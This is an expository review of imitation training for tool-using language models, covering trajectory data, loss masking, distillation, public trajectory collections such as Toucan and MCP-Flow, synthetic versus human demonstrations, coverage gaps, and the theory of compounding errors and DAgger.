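# Training smaller models on a frontier model's tool-use trajectories: data quality, coverage gaps and the limits of imitation

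## Teacher, student and trajectory: what is copied and how

Imitation training on tool-use trajectories is a way to build AI models that can use tools. A developer records a strong language model, the *teacher*, as it searches the web, runs code or sends requests to other software, then trains a second model, the *student*, to reproduce the recordings. The student is usually smaller and so costs less to run. The teacher is often a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and in many cases belongs to another company.

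A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities. The model cannot look up a timetable or run a program by itself, but it can write a request for a tool in a fixed format. A separate program, the *harness*, shows the model the available tools, carries out its requests and inserts the results into the text the model sees. Luo, Wang and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (dated 2027) that the same model can behave quite differently under a different harness.

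### One recorded attempt

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task. In the invented example below, the teacher has one tool, a timetable search, and its first call fails.

| Part | Text | Produced by | Counts in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | Today is 2 March 2026. Tool: `search_trains(origin, destination, date)` lists departures. Dates take the form YYYY-MM-DD. | developer | no |
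| 2. Request | Find the first train from Leeds to York tomorrow. | user | no |
| 3. Reasoning | The timetable tool covers this. Tomorrow is 3 March. | teacher | yes |
| 4. Tool call | `search_trains("Leeds", "York", "3 March")` | teacher | yes |
| 5. Observation | Error: date must have the form YYYY-MM-DD. | tool | no |
| 6. Reasoning | The date format was wrong. The year is 2026. | teacher | yes |
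| 7. Tool call | `search_trains("Leeds", "York", "2026-03-03")` | teacher | yes |
| 8. Observation | 05:14, 05:48, 06:20 | tool | no |
| 9. Answer | The first train leaves at 05:14. | teacher | yes |

Part 1 contains the *interface*, which is the set of names, descriptions and call formats that the harness uses to present tools to the model. Here it consists of the name `search_trains`, its three arguments and two short sentences of description. An *observation* is whatever a tool or environment returns after a call, so the error message in part 5 and the departure times in part 8 are both observations. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) define a trajectory as a series of cycles, each made of a thought, an action and an observation.

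Real trajectories can be much longer, but many follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent that must adapt a program to a new release of a software library. The agent replaces a removed function throughout the program, but the full test suite then reveals a regression. It undoes the change, adds a small compatibility layer instead and reruns the tests.

### From recording to training data

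Training adjusts the student's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the teacher's tokens become more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the *loss*. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which describes the training of a model that works on images by writing code, gives the loss in a typical form. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

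where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the trajectory, $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after everything that came before it, and $m_t$ is a *mask*, equal to 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Suppose the student has the trajectory up to part 7 in view and gives a probability of 0.9 to the token the teacher wrote next. That token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it would add about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the places where the teacher's text is a surprise to the student.

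No tools run during this stage. At every position, the student's input contains the recorded observations and the teacher's earlier tokens rather than its own. The formula also has no term for whether the passenger got the right train. Researchers call this procedure supervised fine-tuning on trajectories (trajectory-SFT), behaviour cloning or imitation training.

The last column of the table follows the usual rule for the mask. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of model training, recommends training on the tokens the model chose and masking whatever the environment produced. To implement this, developers give each masked position a dummy label, commonly −100, which the loss function skips. *TUE-Detector* (2026), on a system that uses tools to spot AI-generated videos, includes an example.

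*ReToolSQL* (2026), on models that write database queries, explains that without a mask on tool outputs, training would teach the model to predict the returned rows and would reward it for memorising the contents of one particular database. That work concerns reinforcement learning, but the argument applies to imitation too. Masked text stays in the student's context, so "05:14" is still available when it learns to write the answer. Instructions and user requests are also masked because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them.

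The standard mask treats good and bad teacher tokens alike. The teacher wrote the failed call in part 4, so the call counts toward the loss, and the student learns to write "3 March" as well as to repair it. A student that followed the description in part 1 would skip the failed call and its repair, which a faithful imitator would reproduce. The loss in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) sums the token losses within each trajectory before averaging over trajectories, so a demonstration with more counted tokens carries proportionally more weight. Under that convention, a trajectory with an error and a repair influences the student more than a clean one.

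Masking observations also means that the student is never trained to predict what a tool will return, so the loss doesn't directly measure whether it knows what `search_trains` does. The student can learn this indirectly, since a good next call often depends on it, but only to the extent that the teacher's tokens are hard to predict without it. Only experiments can show whether a different mask produces a better student.

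### What a closed teacher reveals

Developers often call this whole procedure distillation, a word that first had a more demanding sense. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the full set of probabilities that a large one gives to every possible answer, wrong answers included. Their reason was that the wrong answers carry information. An image classifier will rarely take a BMW for a garbage truck, yet that mistake is many times more probable than taking it for a carrot, and the ratio reflects what the classifier has learned about how things resemble each other. To make such small probabilities count, they computed each one as

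$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for answer $i$ and $T$ is a *temperature*. A higher temperature flattens the distribution.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer. After they corrected a single bias term, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about the shape of a 3 only from the probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

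The next step, training on the teacher's text alone, came in machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had the teacher translate the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring output for each, and trained the student on those outputs as ordinary data. This discards most of the teacher's probability distribution, since a single output held on average about 1.3% of the probability for translation between German and English. The students nonetheless did better on English to German than students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well on the Thai and English pair. Training on text alone can therefore work well, at least for translating individual sentences.

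Kim and Rush also note that a student trained on many texts sampled from the teacher would, on average, have the same training target as one trained on the teacher's full distribution over texts. Trajectory collections are usually far from that limit. Kang and colleagues, for example, drew one trajectory per question and discarded those with wrong answers. They trained on text from their teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even though it is an open-weight model whose probabilities anyone can compute.

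Developers have little choice about what they copy from a closed-source teacher, which customers reach only through an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* states that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API because the provider withholds the necessary information, and suggests "synthetic data" as a better term for current practice. The providers' documentation mostly supports this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that token log probabilities are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off. OpenAI's guide to newer models says that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If the older rule still holds, a developer who records that model's output gets no log probabilities.

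The teacher's reasoning is also mostly unavailable. OpenAI bills customers for its models' reasoning tokens but does not return them in readable form. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, customers get at most a summary written by a different model; newer Claude models omit even that by default, and may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. In *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that Gemini's responses no longer included its thoughts, and a reply confirmed the change and pointed them to summaries.

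For the timetable example, this would leave parts 3 and 6 blank or replace them with a paraphrase. The student would see a call with "3 March", an error and a call with "2026-03-03", with only the error message to connect them. Some closed models do write short visible notes before a call, and a developer can also ask a model to supply reasons afterwards. For some of the database tasks in *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) took correct queries from an existing dataset, ran them, and had GPT-4 fill in the thoughts. A student trained on reasons added afterwards learns from explanations that played no part in producing the call.

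### Off-policy and on-policy training

A *policy* is the rule by which a model picks its next action. Training is *off-policy* when another model reached the situations the student trains on, and *on-policy* when the student reached them itself. Imitation training is off-policy. In the timetable example, the student learns how to continue from the error that the teacher provoked. In use, it might instead write "03/03/26", or swap the two stations and get a plausible but useless list of departures, and no training trajectory shows what to do next. *Coverage* is how much of what a student will meet in use (tools, tasks, errors, dead ends) appears in its training trajectories. When coverage is poor, one mistake can lead to another.

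*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the main on-policy alternative. The model makes its own attempts, a check scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in RL, and that another model's outputs cannot replace them. Imitation training avoids this computation, since a developer can buy or record a set of trajectories once and train any number of students on it.

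### From human demonstrators to recorded models

Demonstrations originally came from people, but Kang and colleagues write that researchers turned to large models for reasoning because human-written reasoning is expensive. Models can also produce demonstrations on a much larger scale. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to produce 126,486 worked solutions containing 469,585 real API calls, with 48 example requests written by human experts to steer it. A model also writes its reasoning next to every action in the same template, which a person at work does not do. These uniform records are easy to check automatically and to mix with other data, though their uniformity later turned out to cause problems.

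*ToolLLM* was among the first large collections of this kind. Qin and colleagues gathered 16,464 APIs from a commercial marketplace, had ChatGPT invent requests for them and search for solutions, and trained a LLaMA model that came close to ChatGPT according to an automatic judge also built on ChatGPT. A few months later, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, used only 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories to raise Llama-2-7B from 14.8% to 26.2% exact answers on HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several steps of research. GPT-4 with the same style of prompt scored 42.0%. In the same month, Zeng and colleagues, in *AgentTuning*, widened the range to six kinds of task, including web shopping, operating systems and databases. They applied a *success filter*, which keeps only trajectories whose result passes a check, and ended with 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 task instructions.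 They also found that a student trained on these trajectories alone did worse on unfamiliar tasks than one also trained on ordinary conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, combined the AgentTuning tasks with ToolLLM's data and examined what students learned from it.

### Skill or resemblance

A student model that answers a hundred timetable questions correctly may have learned to use a tool's description to work out what the tool does, or it may have learned that a question with two place names goes with the string `search_trains`, the two names and a hyphenated date. Relying on familiar names and formats instead of the description is an *interface shortcut*. Either way, the student would get the same score on the tools from training. The two possibilities lead to different results when someone renames the tool, changes the date format or makes the tool return something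 false.

*Agent-FLAN* reports a loss of 0.04 on the fixed template of a trajectory and 0.54 on its content, and concludes that students overfit to the format and fail to grasp the reasoning. These figures alone are weak support, because template words recur in every trajectory and any student will predict them easily. A second result is stronger evidence that the original format held the student back. When the same trajectories were rewritten as ordinary conversation and rebalanced, a 7-billion-parameter student rose from 61.8 to 66.3 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, with slightly fewer training tokens. The paper also describes students that answered in the tool-call template when nobody had asked for a tool, or called functions that did not exist.

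Other results look more like skill. Qin and colleagues' student could use APIs absent from its training with only their documentation, although in the main tests those APIs came from the same marketplace and in the same layout as the training ones. *FireAct* tested GPT-3.5 with a search tool that returned "None" half the time. The model's score fell from 39.2% to 33.6% when it had been trained on trajectories, and from 31.4% to 20.8% when it had only a few examples in its prompt. The trained model's score fell less when the tool returned random results, and the team suspected that the training trajectories already showed GPT-4 recovering from bad searches. If so, the student did well because its data covered that kind of failure, and the result doesn't show how it would handle one the teacher never met. Zeng and colleagues suggested a third explanation, that the student already had the ability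 and the trajectories brought it out, because their training mostly removed elementary faults such as malformed output and repetition.

Part of the difficulty is that a trajectory mixes incidental residue, details specific to one task and reusable patterns, as Luo and colleagues observe. They also note that a trajectory is evidence of competence, not competence itself. The loss is computed token by token over all of this material and cannot distinguish the residue from the reusable patterns.

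There are four kinds of evidence. Builders' reports show that a recipe worked, but a new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, so the cause is hard to isolate. Theoretical work derives what imitation can guarantee, but under assumptions that real models may not meet. Controlled experiments change one element (the data, the teacher, the names or behaviour of the tools, or the training loop) and hold the others fixed. They come closest to showing whether a student has learned the teacher's skill or only resembles the teacher, but they often use small models and narrow tasks. Studies of released models cover the systems people use, but outsiders seldom know what those models were trained on.

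## How trajectory collections are built and what students gain from them

Most public evidence about imitation training on tool use comes from the people who build the training data. A typical report describes how a team gathered tools, wrote tasks and recorded a teacher model's trajectories, then compares a student model's test scores before and after training. The collection method deserves as much attention as the scores because each step determines which situations the student sees in training.

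### Recording teachers on real tools

Toucan, with 1,527,259 trajectories, was the largest public collection of its time. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (*TOUCAN*, 2025) built it using servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to any model. Each server offers a group of related tools, such as tools for weather or hotel booking, with machine-readable descriptions.

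The team started with about 2,800 servers from GitHub and Smithery, a public registry. They kept only those they could reach over the internet without an API key or other credentials, which left 871. They then tried every tool with test questions and dropped servers whose tools returned errors. That left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools.

Five open-weight models wrote the tasks. In the basic version, a model was shown one server's tools, picked one to three of them, and wrote a realistic question that required those tools without naming them. Because the model wrote the question to fit the tools, nearly every task has a solution. In one example, a user wants to see the structure of a company policy document, replace every "Q3 2024" with "Q1 2025" and add footnotes to the last three sections. Another model, Kimi-K2, rated each task from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including realism, the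 difficulty of choosing the right tools, and whether the tools' outputs would stay the same over time. The team chose Kimi-K2 because it was cheap to run and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50.

Three open-weight teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) then attempted the tasks in two different harnesses. Simple rules removed trajectories that had a failed connection, a failure in a tool's response or no tool call. GPT-OSS-120B scored the rest for completeness and conciseness, so it graded some of its own work. For the policy document, the teacher used only one of the three required tools, and the judge gave the trajectory 2 out of 5 for completeness.

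This judge has no correct answer to compare with, so it can only assess whether a request appears to have been met. Builders who know the answer in advance can check more strictly. Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LAM SIMULATOR*, linked each question template to a sequence of calls that computes the answer, and kept only trajectories whose final answer matched it. This approach covers a narrower range of tasks, since their 30 templates for general-purpose tools gave 400 tasks.

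Xu and colleagues added to the basic collection in three ways. They rewrote tasks for different kinds of user and with extra constraints, and extended some tasks into conversations with several requests. They also shuffled server descriptions between tasks so that the listed tools no longer fitted the request. From these mismatched tasks, they kept only the trajectories in which the teacher called no tools. For training, they selected 119,300 highly rated trajectories, less than 8% of the total, and a third of those selected came from mismatched tasks.

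The students were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (7B means 7 billion weights). BFCL V3 tests whether a model produces the correct tool calls. τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate customer service, where the model must talk to a user, follow company rules and use tools. The table gives scores in percent before and after training.

| Student | BFCL V3 | τ-bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 → 58.3 | 15.0 → 22.5 | 16.1 → 17.8 |
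| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7 → 65.1 | 30.9 → 35.2 | 24.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.7 → 70.5 | 38.8 → 42.3 | 29.4 → 31.6 |

The 32B student matched GPT-4.5-Preview, a much larger closed model, which scored 70.3 on BFCL V3. Most of the student's gain came from multi-turn conversations, where its score rose from 26.4 to 46.5. But the 7B student's score fell from 84.2 to 78.5 on one set of simple single-turn calls, and from 16.7 to 10.5 on the telecom part of τ²-bench.

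Xu and colleagues also trained the 14B model on successively larger mixtures of their data. Training on only the basic trajectories raised its overall BFCL score to 60.2, but its score for not calling a tool when none fits the request fell from 68.5 to 46.9, and its success on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 44.5 to 37.0. Adding the mismatched tasks raised the score for not calling a tool to 77.9, and adding the conversations later raised the retail score to 48.5. Some of these later gains may simply reflect more data, but that can't explain why the basic trajectories lowered both scores. In those trajectories some listed tool always fitted the request, and the student apparently learned to call one even when none did.

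### What emulated tools save and what they risk

A collection built on real servers can include only tools that the builders can reach and that respond. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Flow*, sent a web-browsing agent through six MCP marketplaces and gathered 1,166 servers with 11,536 tools, but only 356 of the servers returned valid responses. Most of their data therefore stops at the first call, with 68,733 pairs of a request and a call but only 6,439 trajectories that continue to a tool's response and a final answer.

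They also chose the tool before generating each example. A model wrote a request for that tool, and GPT-4o, told which tool to use, wrote the call. The student had to pick the tool from a list of ten. On servers absent from training, a 4B student's accuracy at picking the tool rose from 74.8% to 98.4%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4o. The student could beat its teacher here because the correct choices in its training data were set by the way the data was built, not by GPT-4o. Complete calls, with the right arguments in the right format, transferred less well. The student got 81.2% of them right on familiar tools and 59.8% on unfamiliar servers. The reference calls in these tests came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours students that have learned its patterns.

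An emulator can replace servers that don't respond. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected documentation for 19,036 tools, grouped into 1,585 servers. When a server was running, the harness called it. When only the documentation was available, an emulator generated a plausible response. The emulator tracked earlier calls in the session to keep its responses consistent, and it made 20% of emulated calls fail, for example with a timeout.

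For the timetable tool in the earlier example, an emulator would use the tool's two-sentence description to make up departures. This needs no server or API key, and the teacher can't accidentally buy a real ticket. Xu and colleagues, who used only real tools, acknowledge that real execution is often slow and costly, and they plan to train an emulator. But an emulator may get the tool's behavior wrong. It might accept "3 March" where the real tool returns an error, and the student would then learn a call that fails in use. Masking the observations doesn't prevent this, because the teacher's next step depends on what the emulator returned.

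Tian and colleagues didn't rely on emulators for reinforcement learning because they think it needs results that a rule can verify. Instead, they generated small programs to act as tools and tested that each returned the expected answer. Their ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe) vary the reward and the irrelevant tools in the list, but not the share of emulated tools, so we can't tell from their scores how much emulation hurt performance.

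On the multi-turn part of BFCL, imitation raised their 14B student from 44.5 to 48.5 and their 32B student from 47.9 to 52.1. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 58.1 and 64.3. But imitation also made both students worse at noticing that they lacked the right tool, as another team had found with a different pipeline. On tasks where a needed tool is missing from the list, the 14B student fell from 39.5 to 25.5 and the 32B student from 52.5 to 40.0. After reinforcement learning, both scored higher on these tasks than they had before imitation, but that stage also added irrelevant tools to every list, so the new material may have contributed as much to the recovery as the training method did.

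### Small students with tools and larger students without

The students so far had between 4 and 32 billion weights. Kang and colleagues tested how small a student can be, using models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Their teacher, with 32 billion weights, worked through 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,000 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. It could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and run Python code. A second group of students of the same sizes learned only from the teacher's written reasoning, without tools.

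Two further techniques helped the students that used tools. The first addressed a weakness in the teacher, which solved 79.2% of 500 MATH problems when it reasoned in text but only 69.2% when it used tools. With tools, it tended to start calculating without first setting out the problem. Kang and colleagues therefore made it begin its tool-use trajectory with the first step of its text reasoning. The second technique applies at inference. At each step the student proposes eight actions, and the harness discards those whose code fails, then picks the action whose result is most common.

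The main finding is that a student with tools roughly matches a student of the next larger size trained on reasoning text alone. The table averages the reported scores over the two in-domain tests (HotpotQA and MATH) and over six out-of-domain tests, three on factual questions and three on mathematics. The students with tools use both techniques.

| With tools | Text only | In domain (tools / text) | Out of domain (tools / text) |
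|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 33.9 / 35.1 | 17.9 / 16.7 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 48.1 / 44.3 | 24.7 / 22.2 |
| 3B | 7B | 54.8 / 51.8 | 30.5 / 27.5 |

The students with tools matched their larger text-only counterparts on average, but not on every test. On the MATH problems, each trailed its counterpart by 11 or 12 points, and strong results on factual questions made up the difference. Some of that advantage came from access to Wikipedia rather than from the students' own ability. When the text-only students also received retrieved documents, the 1.5B one averaged 24.6 over all eight tests, ahead of the 0.5B student with tools at 21.9. The two larger students with tools kept their lead. The smallest student also depended on the two techniques. Without them it averaged 19.2, below the 1.5B text-only student's 21.2.

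Before training, when prompted to use the tools, the 0.5B model averaged less than 2 and the 1.5B model 7.9, often because their code was wrong or the interpreter could not read it. Plain imitation raised these averages to 19.2 and 28.0. The 7B model could already use the tools and gained only about 3 points, from 36.5 to 39.9. For the smallest students, therefore, much of the benefit came from learning to write calls that run, which fits Zeng and colleagues' point about elementary faults.

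Judgement about when to use a tool transferred less well. Smaller students searched less than larger ones and often relied on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer. Kang and colleagues conclude that their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning.

### Synthetic and human demonstrations

The usual argument for synthetic trajectories is that human ones cost too much, and it is a strong argument for web browsing. *Fara-7B* (2025) points out that a single task can take dozens of steps, most of which a person might have to annotate. *Fara-1.5* (2026) puts the cost of Fara-7B's synthetic data at roughly $1 per task. Still, people can record trajectories on a large scale. *OpenCUA* (2025) collected 22,625 desktop tasks, averaging 18.6 steps, from people working on their own computers while a background program captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. One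 task could produce thousands of small mouse and keyboard events, which software had to merge into usable steps.

Student models learned less from early synthetic data than from human data. *OS-Genesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 human and 1,000 synthetic trajectories from Android phones, and the models trained on synthetic data reached a little over 80% of the success rate of those trained on human data.

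A later comparison instead favored synthetic data over human data. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,700 web-browsing trajectories from people with 2,700 synthetic ones from an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, using the same task instructions for both. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the student trained on synthetic data completed 53.0% of tasks and the student trained on human data completed 35.4%. The synthetic-data student also did better on two other tests, by 16.8% to 9.0% and by 24.4% to 19.8%. Adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 synthetic ones made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.7 points on one test and a loss of 0.6 on another.

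Synthetic data therefore outperformed human data in this test, though the two sets differed in more than who performed the task. People explored unfamiliar sites and took detours. The Gemini agent took more direct routes, and it read a structured text description of each page, which gave it information that is hard to see on the screen. The human recordings also contained no reasoning, so a model had to add it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these differences made the human trajectories harder to imitate. Direct routes may not always be better for training, since detours also show how to recover from a wrong turn, and the report describes a student that sometimes repeats the same useless click or scroll without correcting itself.

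A third option is to combine the two sources. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), He, Jin and Liu describe how two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in a single day. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reconstruct the reasoning behind each human action and to propose nine alternative actions at every step, which were not carried out. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter student on several versions of the data and compared the results on 141 Windows tasks.

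| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2 |
| 3,120 Claude trajectories | 26.2 |
| 312 human and 2,808 Claude trajectories | 26.9 |
| 312 human trajectories with Claude's alternatives | 36.0 |

Claude completed 32.6%. The student beat its teacher by about five tasks, too few to show that it had become the better model. The gap between 36.0% and 26.2% is more informative. He et al. attribute it to the human route, which keeps each example on a path that leads to success, whereas errors can build up when Claude works alone. The 3,120 Claude trajectories included every attempt, ten per task, and filtering out the failures might have narrowed the gap. The human-only set was a tenth the size of the others, so its low score is weak evidence about the quality of human data.

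The timings in this experiment don't fit the usual argument for synthetic data either, because a model saves human labour but isn't always faster than a person. People needed about 3 minutes per trajectory. Claude's complete attempts took about 900 hours on virtual machines, or 17 minutes each, while the alternative actions took 3 hours in total because no computer had to carry them out.

### What construction leaves out

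Builders usually start from a tool that can do the job, so collections contain no impossible tasks unless someone adds them. Toucan's mismatched tasks fill only part of this gap. Xu and colleagues kept those in which the teacher made no call, so none show a teacher trying, learning from the results that the task can't be done, and stopping. A study by He and colleagues tested its student on 30 impossible tasks in OSWorld, a set of tasks on Linux computers. The share the student correctly declared impossible fell from 86.7% before training to 63.3% after. The drop is hard to interpret because a model that always gives up would score 100%, and the untrained model completed only 4.4% of the possible tasks.

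Toucan filters out tool failures twice, first by dropping servers that returned errors in testing and then by dropping trajectories that contain a failed response. Hoang and colleagues kept errors only if the teacher corrected them in its next action, which excludes longer repairs. ASTRA's emulator does include failures, at a rate of 20%, but if each call fails independently, a retry works four times out of five. When a real server is down, retries keep failing, and the right response is to find another way or tell the user.

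Tools also change after trajectories are recorded, so a student trained on old recordings may have learned to use tools that no longer exist. Toucan dates from June 2025, and its task ratings favour questions whose answers stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn that servers may degrade or disappear. Hoang and colleagues removed the ToolLLM APIs that didn't work or lacked adequate documentation, which left 3,420 of the original 16,464.

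A success filter removes the tasks that the teacher can't do. MolmoWeb's Gemini agent completed 44.8% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, one of the project's harder tests, so a filter would discard more than half of its attempts at tasks of that difficulty. Other tasks are hard to collect whatever the teacher's ability. *Fara-1.5* notes that data from the open web never shows a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message, so its developers built artificial websites to produce examples of these. Xu and colleagues had to leave out services such as Notion and GitHub because they require an account.

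Long tasks are often scarce too. More than 90% of the human trajectories collected by He and colleagues had at most 15 steps. When the team raised the student's step limit from 30 to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because it didn't notice it had finished and went on to undo its work. The untrained model's success rate also fell, from 14.9% to 11.9%, so short demonstrations may not be the only cause.

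Finally, most of the user requests are invented, and they are unusually clear. *MCP-Flow* checks whether each request contains every detail the tool requires and fills in whatever is missing, so a student trained on its data has few chances to learn to ask for missing details. Toucan's training set includes only tasks with the top rating for clarity and realism, and in its longer conversations the same model plays the assistant and writes the user's follow-up requests. Tian and colleagues rewrote tasks for novices, experts, and terse or wordy users, which varies the style of the requests more than their meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users' requests are messier than invented ones.

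### Whose tests, and whose tools

The teams that build trajectory collections also choose the tests. Gupta et al. generated some of their training tasks on the websites that their benchmarks use. He et al. revised the benchmark used for their main result and removed its impossible tasks. Tian et al. left out the airline part of τ²-bench because they doubted its grading. They also give two scores for the untrained Qwen3-32B on the same BFCL test, 49.6 in one table and 47.9 in another. Imitation added 4.3 points measured from the lower score and 2.5 from the higher. The teams had sensible reasons for most of these choices, but an improvement of a few points can depend on them.

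The tools in the tests often resemble those in training. In Kang and colleagues' out-of-domain tests, the questions are new, but the student still has the same Wikipedia search and Python interpreter. Wang and colleagues' unfamiliar servers come from the same marketplaces as the familiar ones, and the same pipeline generated their test requests.

Toucan offers the best evidence of wider transfer. Its students improved on MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks on 11 real servers. Most of these servers were missing from the training data because they need special configuration. But the servers describe their tools in the same standard layout and do familiar jobs such as web search, navigation and browser automation, so interface shortcuts could account for part of the improvement.

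## What the theory of imitation predicts

The theory of imitation starts with a student that copies its teacher well on the teacher's own trajectories, then works out what can still go wrong when the student acts alone. It addresses how the student's performance depends on the length of the task, the size of the student and what the recordings left out, which a test score doesn't show. Most of the results come from research on robots, driving and video games, where researchers usually call the teacher an expert.

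### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each of them one tool call, and a bad step costs at most 1. In situations the teacher reached, the student departs from the teacher's action with average probability $\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then compound, so that the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

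$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run.

Until its first slip, the student is in situations that the teacher also reached, so its chance of slipping at any one step is about $\varepsilon$. After a slip, it may be in a situation that no trajectory covers. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ steps in total. The first slip can come at any of $T$ steps, so the expected number of extra wrong steps is at most $T \times \varepsilon \times T$.

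With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, the student picks the teacher's action 98% of the time, yet its chance of completing all 50 steps without a slip is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. The bound is $2{,}500 \times 0.02 = 50$, which is the highest cost a 50-step run can have, so it is uninformative here. Actual costs can be much lower. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. In this example, each yes-or-no output depends on the one before, so a slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. For this $\varepsilon$ and $T$, the formula gives 14.6 mistakes, compared with an average of one if someone corrected the student's input after every step.

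The remedy is to reduce errors in the situations the student itself reaches. If $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate there, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, they consider runs in which the student acts for the first $k$ steps and the teacher finishes. With $k = 0$ the teacher does everything, and with $k = T$ the student does. Raising $k$ by one changes who acts at a single step, which adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree there. Adding up all $T$ changes gives $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 1$, the bound for the 50-step task falls from 50 to 1.

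| Steps | Chance of no slip | Quadratic bound | Mistakes in the yes-or-no chain | Linear bound ($u = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 50 | 14.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 200 | 38.2 | 2 |

The linear bound helps only if mistakes are recoverable. In the timetable example, a badly formatted date adds one call, so $u$ is about 1. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even the teacher can't recover it. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound for 50 steps is 50 again.

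Ross and colleagues devised DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the student itself reaches. After ordinary imitation training, the student acts, and the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken. A new student then trains on these examples and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the students meets the linear bound up to a constant. Several methods for correcting language-model students build on this idea.

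The guarantee's $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single student on all the pooled situations, so the guarantee is weak for a student too small to fit them. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss generally isn't. The teacher's guidance must also be good in every situation the student reaches. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) suggests that this can fail when teacher and student write very differently, because the student's text drifts so far from anything the teacher would produce that the guidance becomes unhelpful or even harmful.

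### Why longer tasks need not be worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic penalty owes much to the way the classical analysis counts errors, one step at a time. The usual loss in imitation training, known as log loss, scores the teacher's whole sequence of actions when summed over a trajectory, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete runs. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

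$$\text{teacher's reward} - \text{student's reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could represent. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If a task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R$ is 1 however many steps it takes.

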